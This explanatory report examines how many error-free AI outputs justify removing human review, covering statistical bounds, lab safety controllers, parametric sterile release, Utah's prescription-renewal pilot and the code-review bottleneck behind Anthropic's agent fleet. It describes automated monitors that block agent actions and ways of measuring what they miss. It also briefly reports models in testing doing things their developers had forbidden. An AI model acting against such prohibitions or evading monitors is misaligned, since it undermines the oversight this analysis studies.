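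The company needs more reports if its scientists miss some errors. If they catch 60 per cent of errors, a record with no detected errors limits only the rate of errors they would have noticed. The upper limit on the rate of all errors is then 3 ÷ (0.6*n*), so the company needs about 3,000 reports.

Demanding a perfect record also means that a good system will often fail the test. An AI that gets one report in 1,000 wrong is better than the break-even rate requires, but it has only a 17 per cent chance of producing 1,800 error-free reports in a row. With one error allowed, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the company would need to check about 2,850 reports. It should fix both the number of reports and the permitted errors before it starts. Otherwise it could keep restarting the count until the AI had a lucky run.

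Counting an AI's errors soon becomes impractical when the errors are rare and serious. To show that an AI misjudges fewer than one medicine batch in 10,000, a factory would need it to judge 30,000 batches without a mistake. At 300 batches a year, that would take a century.

### Letting a laboratory earn more autonomy

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, proposes giving a laboratory more autonomy after hundreds of successful operations and withdrawing it after an incident. Under the 3 ÷ *n* rule, 300 successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 per cent. In AutoDNA's week-long run of 9,365 steps, that rate would mean about 94 failed steps. A laboratory might accept that rate if the failures spoiled samples, but not if they caused fires.

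*Safe-SDL* does not rely on the count alone. The laboratory first defines its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it may run, such as maximum temperatures, compatible chemicals and the order of steps. Before each operation, software reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests it against those limits. While the equipment runs, a controller replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one:

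*minimise (command sent − AI's command)², subject to every safety limit*

If the AI asks a heater to warm a vessel by 10 degrees a minute and the safe maximum is 6, the controller limits the rate to 6. If the AI asks for 4, the controller leaves the request unchanged.

This complicates the count, since some operations may succeed only because the controller corrected the AI. That doesn't matter if the controller and its limits stay in place, because the laboratory is relying on the whole system. But if the laboratory wants to loosen the limits, it should count every corrected command as an error by the AI.

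One incident can justify taking autonomy away, even after hundreds of successes, because it can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had considered. The earlier successes are little evidence of how often that failure will happen again. The change in the estimated failure rate is a weaker justification, since a single failure in 300 operations raises the upper limit on that rate only from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

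### Why a new model restarts the count

Clean outputs are evidence about the model that produced them. A new version may fix old errors and introduce others, so the company cannot simply add the new version's outputs to the old total. The same applies to a new kind of case, as the manufacturer in the earlier deviation-rating example found when it took a tool trained on data from a sterile factory and used it at a packaging site.

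Developers now release models faster than some companies could complete the count. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026 and that of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, seven weeks later. A reviewer who checks 18 reports a day needs 100 working days to check 1,800, so a company that always switches to the newest model would never finish the count.

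An organisation could keep using one version of a model, as the European Medicines Agency requires for the liver-biopsy tool it has qualified. Or it could run each new model on past experiments whose reports people have already checked. Scientists would need to examine only the new reports whose conclusions differ from the verified ones. This saves a great deal of time, but only if the new model was not trained on the answers and the old experiments still resemble current ones.

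### How sterile medicines lost a test but kept a signature

A reserved decision stays reserved however many clean outputs there are, but regulators have previously changed the evidence used to make one. For sterile injections, manufacturers traditionally take a sample from each batch, often 20 containers, and wait 14 days to see whether any microbes grow. This test is weak because, if one container in 100 is contaminated, a sample of 20 will include no contaminated ones 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰).

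Under *parametric release*, a manufacturer that sterilises a medicine in its final container can release a batch without a sterility test if records of temperature, pressure and time show that the batch went through a validated sterilisation cycle. Such cycles are designed to leave less than a one-in-a-million chance that a microbe survives in any given container. The FDA first approved parametric release for some injectable products in 1985. In the EU, where Annex 17 to the GMP guide covers the practice, a qualified person still certifies each batch.

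Under an earlier version of Annex 17, a completely new product was unlikely to qualify, because regulators wanted a period of satisfactory sterility tests first. The clean record helped to justify the change, but the main evidence was knowledge of how heat kills microbes, which allowed manufacturers to support a one-in-a-million claim without testing millions of containers.

AI could be used in batch release in a similar way, with the qualified person relying on evidence that a model works within fixed limits instead of reading every record. This approach might suit an image classifier that checks fill levels. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has found a measurement that guarantees its answer is right in the way that temperature and time guarantee sterility.

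### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah went further and let software make a decision that normally belongs to a licensed clinician. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The pilot runs under an agreement that relaxes state rules for the test, and it excludes some riskier drugs, such as opioid painkillers.

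Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. Counting each class separately makes sense, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the AI will do well with antidepressants. But 250 renewals without an error show only that the error rate is below 1.2 per cent, so as many as 120 of the next 10,000 could be wrong. The physicians may also miss some errors among the first 250.

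A renewal is less risky than a new prescription because a doctor has already chosen the medicine. The remaining danger is that something has changed since then, such as the patient's kidney function or their other medicines. A pilot that measured how often the AI noticed such changes would give better evidence than one that counted all renewals together, since most are probably easy.

In Utah, people moved from approving each output to approving a process. The state decides which medicines the AI may handle, and physicians decide whether its first renewals are good enough. Parametric release made the same change for sterility evidence, but each final certificate still needs individual approval.

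### What people do when agents make a billion decisions

AI development has made this shift on a much larger scale. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, so people could not have approved each one.

An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked more than 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

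The block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Anthropic could measure that by planting errors, as a medicines company can to measure its reviewers' catch rate. People's main responsibility in such a system is to decide what the monitors should detect and to test whether they detect it.

More people may also move into this kind of work. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 per cent between January and September. OpenAI attributed the rise to hiring and to existing staff changing focus.

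### Too few reviewers, and fewer skilled ones

A company must do a lot of human review before it can safely do less. Somebody has to check the 1,800 reports, and the scientists qualified to check them have the least time. At Anthropic, human code review had become the main constraint by the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If reviewers cannot keep up, managers may remove a review gate to shorten the queue rather than because the evidence supports it. That would shift the division of labour quickly, but the company might have to reverse the change after the first serious mistake.

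People may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after.

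| | Colonoscopies without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is worrying because the 19 doctors were all experienced. However, the study was not randomised, so patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to correct.

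Either explanation would matter in the antibiotic factory, where inspectors now see only the tablets that the model marks as undecided. Every month, the company can have them inspect some complete trays without the model and record the share of defects they catch. If that share falls, the inspectors have become less able to take over if the model fails.

Over time, automation could also make it harder to train newcomers. Article 49 of the EU's medicines directive generally requires a qualified person to have at least two years of practical experience at a licensed manufacturer, including in testing medicines. Junior staff get that experience by doing the checks that AI is best suited to take over. If factories automate those checks and hire fewer juniors, the law will still require a qualified person for every batch, but fewer people will meet the conditions. Factories may have to keep some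 routine testing for juniors to learn from, even where AI does it better.

### Gates that companies add on purpose

Serious incidents can make a company add checkpoints. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, describes cases since July in which OpenAI, Google and Meta reported that models in testing had done things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

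On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though he said no incident had prompted this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody there may use it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

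These waiting periods would put the proposed agency on the loop, because they give people time to study a model but don't require anyone to approve it. Research can resume once the period ends unless somebody intervenes, much as a US drug trial can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay, because they never saw the original date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety work. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the proposed law would depend too heavily on the regulator and help large developers shut out competitors. Competition could also shorten voluntary delays. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

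The think tank IFP proposes making such restrictions conditional. Policymakers would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A developer that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from that research to making AI safer or putting existing AI to use. This would avoid slowing research before there is a reason to, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a threshold has been passed. Zinner reports that Anthropic has told investors it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

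### Will human gates become the main delay?

Some people expect human approval to become the slowest part of research, and therefore the part to remove. Their argument rests on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

*overall speedup = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ k]*

Suppose people spend 10 per cent of a project's time on review, and AI makes everything else 20 times faster. If review takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up 6.9 times, and review takes up 69 per cent of the new total time. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than 10 times faster.

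The Next Web reports that Anthropic calls its code-review bottleneck a textbook example of this law. The law may also help explain a contrast in METR's findings. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had only about doubled. If AI made a little over half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so exaggeration may explain much of the contrast.

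The argument is much weaker for medicines, where human approval is seldom the slowest step. If the antibiotic's trial takes two years and its ethics committee takes two months, removing the committee would save less than 8 per cent of the total time. Patients would still have to take the medicine, and doctors would have to wait to see whether the infection returned. AI can shorten the committee's work without replacing its vote, for example by finding gaps in the application before the members meet.

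For a capability gap, the calculation of whether a review is worthwhile should include the cost of delay. Suppose waiting for a scientist to review each experimental report costs the company $1,100. Adding this to the $400 for the scientist's time and $100 for false alarms already counted raises the total from $500 to $1,600. The break-even error rate rises in proportion, from 0.17 per cent to about 0.53 per cent ($1,600 ÷ $300,100), so about 560 clean reports, rather than 1,800, would be enough to justify removing the gate. If reviewers caught only 60 per cent of errors, the company would need about 940.
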